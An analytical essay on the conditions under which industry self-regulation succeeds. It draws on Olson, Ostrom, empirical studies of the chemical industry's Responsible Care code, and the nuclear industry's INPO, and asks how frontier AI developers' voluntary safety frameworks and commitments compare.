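# When industry self-regulation works, and whether frontier AI developers meet the conditions

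## What industry self-regulation is and what counts as success

Industry self-regulation means rules of conduct that firms write for themselves, individually or through a joint body, and agree to follow even though no law requires them to. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear plant operators, shipping companies and commodity exchanges have all tried it, and the companies that build the most advanced AI systems are trying it now. Supporters describe it as a middle way between government regulation, which can be slow and intrusive, and leaving matters to the market. Critics expect firms to sign up without changing their behavior, and there are real cases that support each view.

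A company can write a code for itself and change it whenever it likes. Rivals can also write one together, usually through a trade association, and then each depends on the others to follow it. Brookings (2016) treated these as separate kinds of code in a set of case studies, alongside codes that firms develop with other bodies. Academic work often uses "industry self-regulation" only for the joint kind. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the US chemical industry, use it for standards that a trade association sponsors. The self-regulatory organisations of US finance are a borderline case, as they are industry bodies that make and enforce rules for their members under a government agency's supervision.

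Individual and joint self-regulation address different problems. If customers, campaigners and officials can tell a careful firm from a careless one, the careful firm benefits from its own care and needs no agreement with other firms. Lenox (2003) argues in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that joint rules become attractive when outsiders cannot tell firms apart and hold the whole industry responsible for its worst members. Firms in that position may also hope to remove the case for a stricter law, a motive called regulatory preemption.

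### Why joint restraint is hard

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if every member is rational and would gain. In his account, members will leave the work to one another unless the group is small or something rewards or coerces each member separately. Social scientists had long assumed that such groups would act.

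Suppose an industry has n identical firms, and a safety measure costs the firm that takes it c and improves the industry's standing by an amount worth B to all the firms together. The industry as a whole gains if B is greater than c, but the firm that pays gets only its own share, B/n, so it has a reason to act alone only if B/n is greater than c. If c is $10 million and B is $60 million, a firm in an industry of two gets back $30 million and has a reason to act. In an industry of ten it gets back only $6 million and does not, although all ten firms would be far better off if they all paid. Free riding means enjoying the benefit of other firms' restraint without bearing its cost, and in the industry of ten it is each firm's best choice whatever the others do.

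Small numbers also make it easier for firms to bargain. Olson (2008), in the reference entry *collective action*, points out that when there are only two large firms, each one's conduct visibly changes the other's profits, so they have a reason to bargain until they reach the best outcome for both. In a very large group, nobody's defection is noticeable and there is nothing to bargain over. Large groups that do organise have usually found what he calls selective incentives, which are rewards or punishments that depend on whether a member has contributed its share. Professional associations, for instance, offer certification, referrals and insurance only to members.

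In Olson's account, the member with the most at stake tends to bear a disproportionate share of the cost while small members free-ride. King and Lenox use this to explain why a company like DuPont would join a chemical safety code while expecting others to shirk. By the same logic, a few firms that can agree on safety can also agree on prices, and competition law exists partly to stop them. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often restrict the penalties an industry can impose on members who break a collective agreement.

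The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the problem its best-known illustration in 1968. Herders share a pasture that is open to all. Each gains the full value of one more animal and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Many readers concluded that only private ownership or a government could prevent this outcome.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom disagreed, citing fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had governed for long periods. Hardin's herders behave like the prisoners in the textbook dilemma, who cannot talk to each other, but real herders can. In laboratory experiments, Ostrom and her colleagues gave eight people tokens to divide between an investment with a fixed return and a shared one whose return depended on what everybody put in. The group would have earned the most by putting 36 tokens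 into the shared investment. Game theory predicted 64, and people who could not communicate put in even more. Letting people talk reduced the overuse, even though nothing held them to their word.

The self-governing systems in Ostrom's field cases relied on more than talk. They had rules about who could use the resource and how much each could take, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started low and rose with repeated offences. Her reply to Hardin is that users can govern a shared resource if they can negotiate rules, observe one another and enforce what they agreed. Hardin's gloomy prediction held up well where people did not know one another and could not communicate.

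How far this applies to companies is an open question because, as King and Lenox observe, most of the research concerned natural resources that people own in common. Firms have weaker ways to punish one another. Lenox cites Ostrom's example of New England lobster communities, where fishermen who take too much find the buoys cut from their traps. A trade association cannot destroy a member's property or organise a boycott, and any member that dislikes its punishment can resign. Conduct inside a factory is also harder to observe than a boat in a harbour.

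When a joint scheme can neither screen its members nor check them, King and Lenox expect it to fail in two ways. In adverse selection, poor performers join the scheme to hide among better ones. In moral hazard, members do less than they promised because nobody can check. In both cases the offender is a certified member, unlike a free rider who stays outside. Membership can even protect a firm after an accident, because the firm can show a court that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox call this a smoke screen. A common code also hides the differences in how firms would otherwise have responded to public pressure, from which outsiders could have learned something about them.

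Some people think self-regulation can work without formal penalties. In this view, which King and Lenox describe and then test, an industry association can shame a lagging company in a closed meeting of chief executives, spread norms that change what managers think their job is, and share methods that both reduce harm and save money. These mechanisms are real, but the last works only for safety measures that pay for themselves, and a collective agreement is needed for the ones that don't.

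### Two yardsticks

The resource users Ostrom studied were protecting themselves from one another. An irrigator who takes too much water harms the other irrigators, so a rule that serves the group also protects the water. An industry association, by contrast, protects its members from the reaction to what they do to other people. A chemical plant that leaks harms its neighbours first, and harms other chemical companies only later, by changing what the public and the government think of them.

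Studies of self-regulation measure success in two ways and often mix them. They look at harm to the public, such as accidents, injuries and toxic releases, and at harm to the industry's standing, which shows up in opinion polls, share prices and whether legislatures pass new laws. The founders of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's 1989 code, cared about both and hoped that better performance would improve public opinion. The two measures can give different results. Andrew King, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, recounts that an early study found members cutting toxic emissions more slowly than non-members, while other research credited the same programme with raising chemical firms' share prices.

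The public has reason to care about the first yardstick. The second, the industry's standing, matters mainly as a motive, because a firm that expects no gain in standing has little reason to join. It is a poor substitute for the first as a measure of success, because a smoke screen improves an industry's standing by hiding which members are dangerous. Lenox defines self-regulation as providing public goods beyond what the law requires, so a code that changed nothing would not count. It seems better to call such a code self-regulation and investigate its effect separately.

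Whether a scheme counts as a success also depends on what it is compared with. Most studies compare members with non-members. But if a scheme persuaded a legislature to drop a strict law, its members could outperform non-members and the public could still be worse off than under the law. I know of no simple correction for this, because nobody can observe what the law would have done.

The first yardstick is hard to apply to frontier AI. Researchers can count toxic releases from American factories because the factories report them every year to a government database. The harms that worry people most about advanced AI are rare or have not yet happened, so evidence has to come mostly from developers' conduct: which tests they ran, which safeguards they applied, and whether they kept to their own rules when doing so became expensive.

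### Frontier AI developers and the rules they have written

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) stress in *From Principles to Rules* that the frontier keeps moving and that only a handful of developers can be at it at once. Their examples were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which still build the strongest public models as of December 2026, with Chinese developers some months behind.

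Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply when it finds them. A framework typically covers a few kinds of danger, such as help with biological weapons or with hacking. For each, it sets a capability threshold, the level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards, and describes the tests for whether a model has reached it. The safeguards are mainly security against theft of the model and limits on what users can get it to do. The developer chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can revise the document, so a framework is self-regulation by a single firm.

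Governments have tried to bring these separate promises together. In July 2023, after hearings in Congress and a meeting at the White House, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised to have outside experts help test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several continents went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework, define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Neither pledge created a body to check compliance or a penalty for violations. The Seoul signatories agreed to the same wording, but each set its own thresholds, so the pledge falls somewhere between a private code and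 a joint one. A further White House commitment followed in September 2026.

Schuett and colleagues count all this as self-regulation, together with the work of joint bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, and advise governments not to rely on it. They argue that market incentives push developers to spend too little on safety, and that outsiders bear the costs of a failure, which could exceed what the developer could pay. They add that democratic governments ought to have a say in a technology that may transform society. This last argument would hold even if developers kept every promise, so it isn't really about whether self-regulation works. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues had already called self-regulation an important first step that was unlikely to be enough. Several of those researchers worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though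 they did not speak for their employers.

### The conditions, and how researchers found them

Research on older industries suggests eight conditions that help firms keep joint rules:

- The industry has few firms, so each keeps a noticeable share of what its own restraint earns.
- The firms hold similar beliefs about what the danger is and how serious it is.
- Safety is affordable beside what a firm could gain by cutting corners while its rivals do not.
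- Outsiders judge the firms together, so that one firm's failure costs the others.
- The firms have agreed standards precise enough for a breach to be recognisable.
- Outsiders can see what each firm actually does.
- Rivals inspect one another and have some way to penalise what they find.
- A government is ready to regulate if the firms fail, and the firms believe it.

Many of the schemes also began after a disaster, which leaves it unclear whether the conditions would have been enough without one.

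Some of the eight items on this list can work against each other, so their benefits may not simply add up. Firms that share a reputation have a reason to police one another, but they share it because outsiders cannot tell them apart. If outsiders could fully see each firm's conduct, careful firms could be rewarded individually and would have less reason for a joint scheme. Visibility probably still helps on balance, because it also exposes firms that join a scheme to hide poor conduct.

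Researchers arrived at conditions like these largely by comparing industries. Drawing on such comparisons, King puts sanctions first, followed by impartial checks on compliance and forums where members can revise the rules. Lenox describes comparing, with Jennifer Nash, four trade-association programmes that covered more than 4,000 US firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who did not comply, and the less successful ones did not. He rightly offers this link as a conjecture, because although 4,000 firms is a large sample for studying which firms join, the evidence on expulsion comes from only four programmes.

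The conditions also tend to occur together. The US nuclear industry has both mutual inspection and a government regulator that can shut a plant. According to King, when the chemical industry reformed its code, it changed the leadership, brought in outside verification and set up a procedure for disciplining members, so any later improvement could be due to one of these changes or to all of them. Nash found that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and governments regard as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. The comparison therefore leaves out industries that never came under suspicion, and can't show whether the other conditions have any effect without public pressure. In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King says that "we don't know enough about how self-regulation is sustained."

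The support for each condition therefore comes partly from the cases and partly from the reasoning behind it. Olson's arithmetic and some examples support the condition of having few participants. Other conditions depend more on evidence from one or two industries. In those industries, a detail of how the scheme ran, such as who read the inspection reports and what happened next, can be stronger evidence than the fact that the industry did well.

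## Responsible Care: what studies measured in the chemical industry

US chemical plants must report their toxic releases and serious accidents to the government whether or not they belong to a safety scheme. Economists can therefore compare plants inside Responsible Care with plants outside it, which they can't do for most industry codes. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the code in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt it to stay in the association. A decade later, the association's roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output by volume.

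### A code about management

Responsible Care consisted of ten guiding principles and more than 100 management practices, grouped into six sets. The sets covered emergency planning with neighbours, pollution prevention, process safety (preventing fires, explosions and leaks), workers' health, transport, and the way suppliers and customers handle chemicals. King and Lenox point out that these were rules about inputs. They required a company to carry out certain functions and employ certain specialists, but did not limit how much it could emit. The pollution rules, for instance, called for continuing reductions in waste, preferably at the source, but let the company decide the amount, so it could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

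Each year a company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Jennifer Nash recounts in *Industry Codes of Practice* that the association was slow to strengthen this system. At first members had no deadline for putting the code's practices in place, and only a consultant who added up the results knew how any particular member was doing. In 1996 the board told members to have all the practices in place by the end of 1999, and began giving a committee the names of those that lagged behind. Board members and staff then contacted these companies and urged them to do more. From 1998 each member had to set at least one performance goal and report on it publicly, and in 2000 the board decided to rank members from 1 to 191 on parts of the code and send all of them the ranking.

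The association's stated policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the code. It said it had never expelled one, although some firms reportedly resigned under pressure. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

### Pollution

King and Lenox adjusted emissions for toxicity and plant size, since some chemicals do more harm per pound and big plants usually emit more than small ones. For toxicity, they used the federal thresholds for accidental spills, which require a company to act after releasing one pound of arsenic or 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. For size, they calculated how much a plant with a given number of employees typically emitted in each line of chemical production each year, and scored every plant by how far it was above or below that figure. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging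 to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. There were 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

Firms were more likely to be members in 1990 if their plants were dirtier than expected for their size and line of business, or if they were in a dirtier line of business. This doesn't establish adverse selection, because the association had existed since 1872, mainly to protect its members from regulation. A dirty firm that already belonged in 1989 only had to stay, so its membership doesn't show that it joined to hide its poor performance. Firms that joined later provide better evidence. They were also somewhat dirtier than firms that stayed out, but so were the firms that left.

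King and Lenox then found that members improved more slowly than non-members from 1990 to 1996, after adjusting for size, line of business and how dirty a firm was at the start. The gap was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes, but statistically significant.

When the researchers repeated the comparison with fixed effects, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This method compares each firm only with itself at other times, which removes any permanent difference between members and non-members that the researchers couldn't measure, such as old equipment or unusually careful reporting. But a firm that was a member for the whole period then provides no information about the effect of membership, so the estimate depends on the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996.

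With so few firms, a loss of statistical significance can mean either that there is no effect or that the data can't detect one. At the firm level, the estimated gap grew from 0.045 to 0.070 on King and Lenox's scale, while its standard error nearly tripled. At the plant level, the gap shrank to almost nothing. King and Lenox sensibly concluded that one should hesitate to say the code made its members worse, but can be more confident that it didn't make them improve faster than nonmembers.

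I find another of King and Lenox's comparisons more informative because it includes the three years before the code began. After 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut their total toxicity-weighted emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for association members rose by only about 2 points. The difference remained significant with fixed effects, since every firm that belonged to the association both before and after 1990 could now contribute to the estimate. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn attention to the firms outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully in 1990 and so had less room to improve.

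The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully announce large reductions that Responsible Care did not cause. The association's own statistics therefore can't show whether the program reduced emissions. For example, the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6 percent fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017 but gives no figure for non-members.

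These comparisons don't establish why members lagged. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that differences in which firms chose to join could bias the results in either direction. Firms that found pollution hard to cut might have joined to learn from others, in which case members would lag even if the code helped them. Firms that were about to clean up anyway might have joined to get the credit, which would make a useless code look effective.

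The researchers addressed this with what economists call instruments, which are factors that make a plant's owner more likely to join but don't otherwise affect that plant's pollution. In their example, local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, which makes membership cheaper for the whole company. A Dow plant in Louisiana may then become a member's plant although nothing has changed in Louisiana. For companies with only one plant, they used facts such as whether the firm had belonged to the association before the code existed.

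The version published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. In this version, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of reductions. Membership also raised pollution relative to plant size by 15.1 percent.

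I trust the direction of this result more than its size. In an earlier draft, the same economists found no difference on average in most versions of their model and a rise of 7 to 9 percent in a few. The method also fails if events in New Jersey affect Louisiana by some other route. The code would look better than it was if Dow copied its cleaner process from New Jersey to Louisiana, and worse if Dow moved its dirtiest production there. Still, neither team found that members cut pollution faster than non-members. The later study also covers the years in which the association was naming and ranking its laggards, while King and Lenox's data end in 1996, when that pressure had barely begun.

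### Accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached nearly the opposite result for safety. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* counts accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They found 304 of these at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. In the raw figures, members had a higher accident rate than non-members, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12.

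Member plants may be more dangerous to begin with, so the economists again needed an instrument. Federal law requires some firms to make deep cuts in hazardous air pollutants whether or not they join. The code's pollution rules cost those firms little extra, so they joined more readily. The equipment these firms install burns off or absorbs fumes before they leave the plant, but does little to prevent explosions or falls. After this adjustment, membership lowered accidents at members' plants by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69 percent.

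That number is probably much too high. It is significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than most researchers use, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents. When the economists instead matched member plants with similar non-member plants, the reduction was 0.66 accidents for every 100 plants, less than a quarter as large. The main model also estimates, impossibly, that without the code members would have had more accidents of the kinds most closely related to it (6.70 a year for every 100 plants) than accidents of all kinds (4.31). The economists estimate that even the smaller reduction saved about $180 million a year.

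They attribute the contrast with pollution to the different costs and benefits of the two goals for a company. A serious accident can destroy property, injure workers, and raise insurance and legal costs. Preventing one depends heavily on senior managers' attention, and Responsible Care gave chief executives reasons to pay attention, since they had to sign the yearly report and face their counterparts at regional meetings. Workers also want a safe plant, so they are likely to follow safety instructions from senior managers. Cutting pollution often means buying new equipment or redesigning a process, and the company may get nothing back for cutting pollutants that the law doesn't cover.

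This explanation is plausible, and it fits the expectation that an association's shared methods work best when a safety measure pays for itself. Some of the contrast could also be statistical, since the accident study used a different instrument and covered only 304 events.

Membership also brought some relief from government inspectors. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, studied workplace safety inspections, mainly planned ones, which don't depend on how a plant is performing at the time. Members had fewer planned inspections, and possibly more lenient ones, although their overall chance of being inspected was no lower. If members had fewer accidents than their hazards would predict, inspectors were right to spend more of their time elsewhere; otherwise, inspectors were rewarding membership alone.

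### Outside certification from 2005

From the mid-1990s, members could volunteer for an outside review. A team of industry managers and outsiders, at least one of them from the local community, interviewed a company's staff and confirmed that it had, for example, a written plan for responding to a transport accident. Nash notes that the team didn't judge whether the plan would work.

The association announced in 2002 that it would make independent certification compulsory. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a 2013 conference paper by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, describes the change. By 2002 government rules covered about 75 percent of the activities in the original code, up from 13 percent in 1988, so much of Responsible Care no longer went beyond the law. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete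 their first audits. Accredited auditing firms visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. The auditors check that the company has a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing progress towards them, but they don't hold it to any particular level of emissions.

In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), the same three economists, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the certification requirement. Certification had no statistically discernible effect on average emissions across several models, including ones that accounted for differences between firms that choose to join and firms that don't.

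Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and didn't find a significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents either. This is weaker evidence than the emissions result, because if serious accidents stayed about as rare as in the 1990s, roughly one a year for every 100 plants, a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

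Audits of management systems have a better record outside Responsible Care. The association modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Of the studies of that standard reviewed by Vidovic and colleagues, the two they consider most systematic both found that certified plants cut their pollution more than uncertified ones. Several early studies also found benefits but had weaknesses in their data and methods, and one from 2005 found no link between certification and lower emissions. ISO 14001 certification is voluntary, while Responsible Care imposed audits on every member, including those with no interest in improving. That may explain some of the difference in results, even though the researchers tried to correct for self-selection.

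### Why firms stayed in

Firms could easily leave Responsible Care and still benefit from any improvement in the industry's reputation. Lenox's *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (2006) examines whether members stayed for a benefit that only members get or to sustain a scheme that helped the whole industry. Ten years of data on chemical firms fitted the second explanation.

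Such a motive makes sense mainly for large firms like DuPont, which have the most at stake. In his 2003 paper, Lenox thought the programme would probably end if they left, but that nobody would mind if a small firm stayed out. He expected the large firms to tolerate members that did little, though they would prefer them to leave. He also described a few companies that reduced pollution on their own without joining. Some were famous or foreign firms already under pressure, and some might have damaged their reputations by joining a scheme full of dirtier companies.

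The inspection results complicate this a little, because lighter planned inspections benefited only members. Firms may have stayed for both reasons. Neither reason requires the code to reduce pollution, so Responsible Care's survival for decades is poor evidence that it did. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), noticed the same pattern in research on several schemes, which had found benefits to the firms but no sign that members did less harm.

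### Sanctions, outside checks and input rules

King and Lenox concluded that industry self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Their evidence shows that Responsible Care, which lacked sanctions, failed to speed up its members' pollution cuts. It can't show that sanctions would have worked, because the association expelled nobody in the years they studied, so there is no stricter period for comparison. The support for expelling members comes from the comparison of four trade-association programmes and from the contrast between Responsible Care and the nuclear industry, where INPO could turn to a government regulator.

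King and Lenox therefore hypothesized that self-regulation may need sanctions administered by "informed outsiders". A company judging its rivals may be biased, or may use a penalty to hurt a competitor. The outsiders also need to be able to investigate individual firms, or they have no basis for penalizing them. Government regulators, independent certifiers, journalists and campaign groups could all fill this role. King and Lenox gave the example of film ratings, which the American film industry leaves to an independent board.

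Mandatory certification only partly tested this idea. The auditors were outsiders, but they learned only about a company's management systems and had no emissions limit to enforce, so they could certify a company that had a well-run process for setting modest goals. The result is good evidence against relying on such audits to cut pollution. It is much weaker evidence against relying on outsiders who measure harm directly and can penalise a firm for it, an approach Responsible Care has not tried.

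The weakness may lie more in what the code requires than in how compliance is checked. Requiring certain practices can work when the firm already benefits from the result and mainly needs its managers to pay attention, which is the most likely reason that accidents fell. When other people benefit instead, a company can carry out every required practice and still pollute as much as before, and even a strict auditor would find it compliant.

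Safety frameworks for frontier AI share some of this problem. Capability thresholds are defined by what a model can do, but the commitments attached to them are mostly to run certain tests and apply certain safeguards, and a developer can do both without making a catastrophe much less likely. Outsiders would also struggle to detect this. King and Lenox studied one of the most closely measured industries in the United States, and they warned that an investigation like theirs would be almost impossible in many others.

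## Nuclear power and aviation: how two apparent successes worked

The American nuclear industry's safety scheme, run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), has most of what Responsible Care lacked. Inspectors go into the plants, rival chief executives see the grades, and a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can close a plant. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission told the industry that it should also set and police its own standards. Two months later the plant operators founded INPO.

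Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO ever since, according to INPO's own chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Its 22 members pay dues based on how many sites and reactors they own, and these dues provide most of INPO's budget of about $110 million. The members' chief executives fill most of its board, so the companies under inspection choose the head of the inspectorate, which looks like a weak design on paper.

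### Inspecting and grading a plant

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, described INPO's inspections in detail because it wanted to know whether oil drillers could copy them. At the time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks reviewing data the plant had sent ahead, two weeks on site, and one or two more weeks writing its report and going over it with INPO's president. On site, it watched operators handle emergencies in a simulator and, where possible, observed real startups and shutdowns.

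INPO matches industry salaries, so it can hire inspectors who know as much as the people they inspect. Inspectors borrowed from rival companies also take what they learn back to their own plants. Since 2021 INPO has alternated full reviews with smaller visits, whose size depends on the plant's record. Its staff follow each plant's operating data in between.

The team scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and reports the score to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting. Once a year, INPO's president gathers all the chief executives in a private room and reveals every site's score. Any of them whose plant scored a 4 has to explain it there. At the dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. Around 2010, about 40 percent of sites had a 1, 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and the rest had a 3 or 4. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), a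 utility executive says that executives return calls from INPO's CEO immediately.

### What a poor grade costs

A poor grade from INPO raises a company's insurance bill. US law limits what operators owe other people after an accident, but they still need cover for damage to their own plants, decontamination and lost power. They buy it from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities set up. NEIL sees INPO's evaluations and charges less for sites with top grades.

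NEIL also requires a policyholder to belong to INPO or to prove that it has arranged equivalent oversight. No company had ever tried the alternative, and the spill commission expected that NEIL's board would quickly discuss dropping any company that left INPO. A chemical firm that disliked Responsible Care could resign from its trade association, but a nuclear operator that left INPO would risk losing its insurance.

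If a plant doesn't improve, INPO watches it more closely, sends in experts from other utilities and can require a recovery plan. INPO's chief executive then takes the matter to the member's chief executive and, if necessary, its board. The last step is to suspend the company's membership. If INPO staff discover a violation of federal rules that the company hasn't reported, INPO must also make sure the NRC learns of it.

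INPO didn't have all this authority at the start. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, some members challenged it in its first five years, and it became stronger after a review by senior executives.

### Peach Bottom

King and Lenox report that INPO has twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They don't name the plants. The most likely candidate for the shutdown is Peach Bottom, which Philadelphia Electric ran in Pennsylvania. The spill commission says that INPO's concerns there prompted the NRC's order.

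A January 1988 letter gives a different order of events. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote it to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board, and the company forwarded it to the NRC (Austin, 1988). According to Pate, INPO found clear evidence of decline at Peach Bottom in December 1984. It inspected again a year later, sooner than normal, and gave the plant a 5. The company's managers were defensive at the exit meeting, so INPO sent a special letter and then a team to check on progress. In October 1986 it inspected again and raised the grade to a 4.

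The NRC closed the plant on March 31, 1987, after hearing that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make its operators more professional. The engineers had failed to get the company's managers to act. In later interviews, witnesses said that operators had played video games and thrown paper balls in the control room, and that on one occasion everyone there was asleep.

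Pate's chronology lists no message from INPO to the NRC before the shutdown. More than nine months after it, he asked the company to show his letter to the NRC's leaders, the insurer and the plant's co-owners. The NRC also had its own concerns. Its June 1986 assessment had criticised the plant's management, and its chairman had met the company's chief executive privately that November. If Peach Bottom is the case King and Lenox had in mind, the disclosure didn't cause the shutdown.

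INPO had identified the problem more than two years before the shutdown, but its grades, letters and peer visits had not been enough to fix it. INPO gained influence after the NRC acted. An industry panel that INPO convened condemned the company's recovery plan, INPO gave the plant another 5, and several top executives eventually lost their jobs. The spill commission says that a 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running after its first 5, so if that is the rule now, it must have been adopted later.

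### What the regulator and the public can see

INPO keeps its grades and reports confidential. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an investigation by Congress's auditors, describes the regulator's access to the reports. From August 1990, the NRC's inspectors at each plant had to read INPO's reports on it and check that the company had reported any serious safety problem. The inspectors could not keep copies or base regulatory action on the reports, and NRC staff couldn't cite a case of using one for oversight.

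GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO in place of its own inspections. But the NRC had earlier cut its special inspections of plants' management systems from ten in 1981 to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. It published about 90 safety notices a year, but over two years it dropped about 12 others because INPO had already warned the plants privately. The public never saw INPO's warnings, so GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless.

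INPO defends its secrecy by arguing that people speak frankly to inspectors only in private, and that a company facing publicity would defend itself and aim for the legal minimum. That seems plausible, since Philadelphia Electric's managers were defensive even about private criticism. But secrecy means outsiders have to take the grades on trust. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and has questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Without the NRC's separate inspections, INPO's secrecy could easily become the kind of smoke screen that King and Lenox feared in the chemical industry.

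### Whether INPO made plants safer

Plants have become safer by most available measures. The spill commission reported that the industry had sharply reduced automatic emergency shutdowns and cut collective radiation accident rates by a factor of six since the 1980s. INPO had not given any site a 5 since the late 1980s. According to INPO, the median plant is now available to produce more than 93 percent of its maximum output, and radiation doses and industrial accidents are near their lowest recorded levels. But emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two record-low years, and INPO admits that the industry is struggling to halve the number of serious failures from its 2021 level.

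It is much harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as they could in the chemical industry. The NRC also tightened its rules and inspections after Three Mile Island. Some weak plants closed, which would raise the average even if no other plant improved. From the 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition. Owners that earned money only when their reactors were running then had a new reason to prevent breakdowns.

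INPO's chapter describes several smaller episodes in which performance improved after INPO stepped in, though it might have improved anyway. Failures of plants' main generators doubled between 1999 and 2003. INPO began sending review teams in 2004 and stopped when performance improved. In 2016 it noticed operators making more basic mistakes, made more than 20 review visits over the next two years, and reported a lasting improvement. INPO steps in after a bad run, and a bad run often ends by itself, so a fair test would compare similar plants that did and did not get a visit.

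In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees presents the nuclear industry's transformation after Three Mile Island as a surprising success for self-regulation. In his account, unsafe utilities threatened all the others, which helped unite companies that had each behaved like an "island unto itself". He wrote before most of the industry faced competition, so later changes in the electricity market can't explain the early improvement he described, though the NRC's reforms could.

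Serious lapses have also occurred since. In the fall of 2001 NRC inspectors were so worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio that they drafted an order to shut it down. Senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to an inspector general's report summarised in SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. In February 2002 workers found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel reactor vessel. Neither INPO's regular evaluations nor the NRC had prevented it. In 2003 INPO launched a programme of visits focused on leaks and corrosion.

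An earlier failure at the same plant showed the weakness of checking only management systems, a weakness that Responsible Care's certification shares. An NRC team reviewed Davis-Besse's management controls in the summer of 1984 and did not detect the potential for the equipment failures that later disabled the plant's feedwater system. The NRC then switched to inspections that examined the hardware.

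INPO probably made plants safer, because it found real problems early and its members had strong reasons to listen. The size of its contribution is unknown.

### Aviation

Airlines have a similar motive to cooperate, since a crash by one can frighten passengers away from all of them. Unlike in INPO's system, their confidential reports come from individuals. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, set up a reporting system in 1976 and had the space agency NASA run it. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics describe their mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes the names before sharing the lessons. In return, the FAA generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations they report promptly. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The offer is attractive only because the FAA can otherwise fine people or suspend their licences.

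In the late 1990s the FAA and the industry also created the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which airlines, manufacturers, unions and officials study accidents and flight data together and agree on safety measures. Companies then adopt these measures voluntarily. The team includes regulators, whereas INPO keeps the NRC at a distance.

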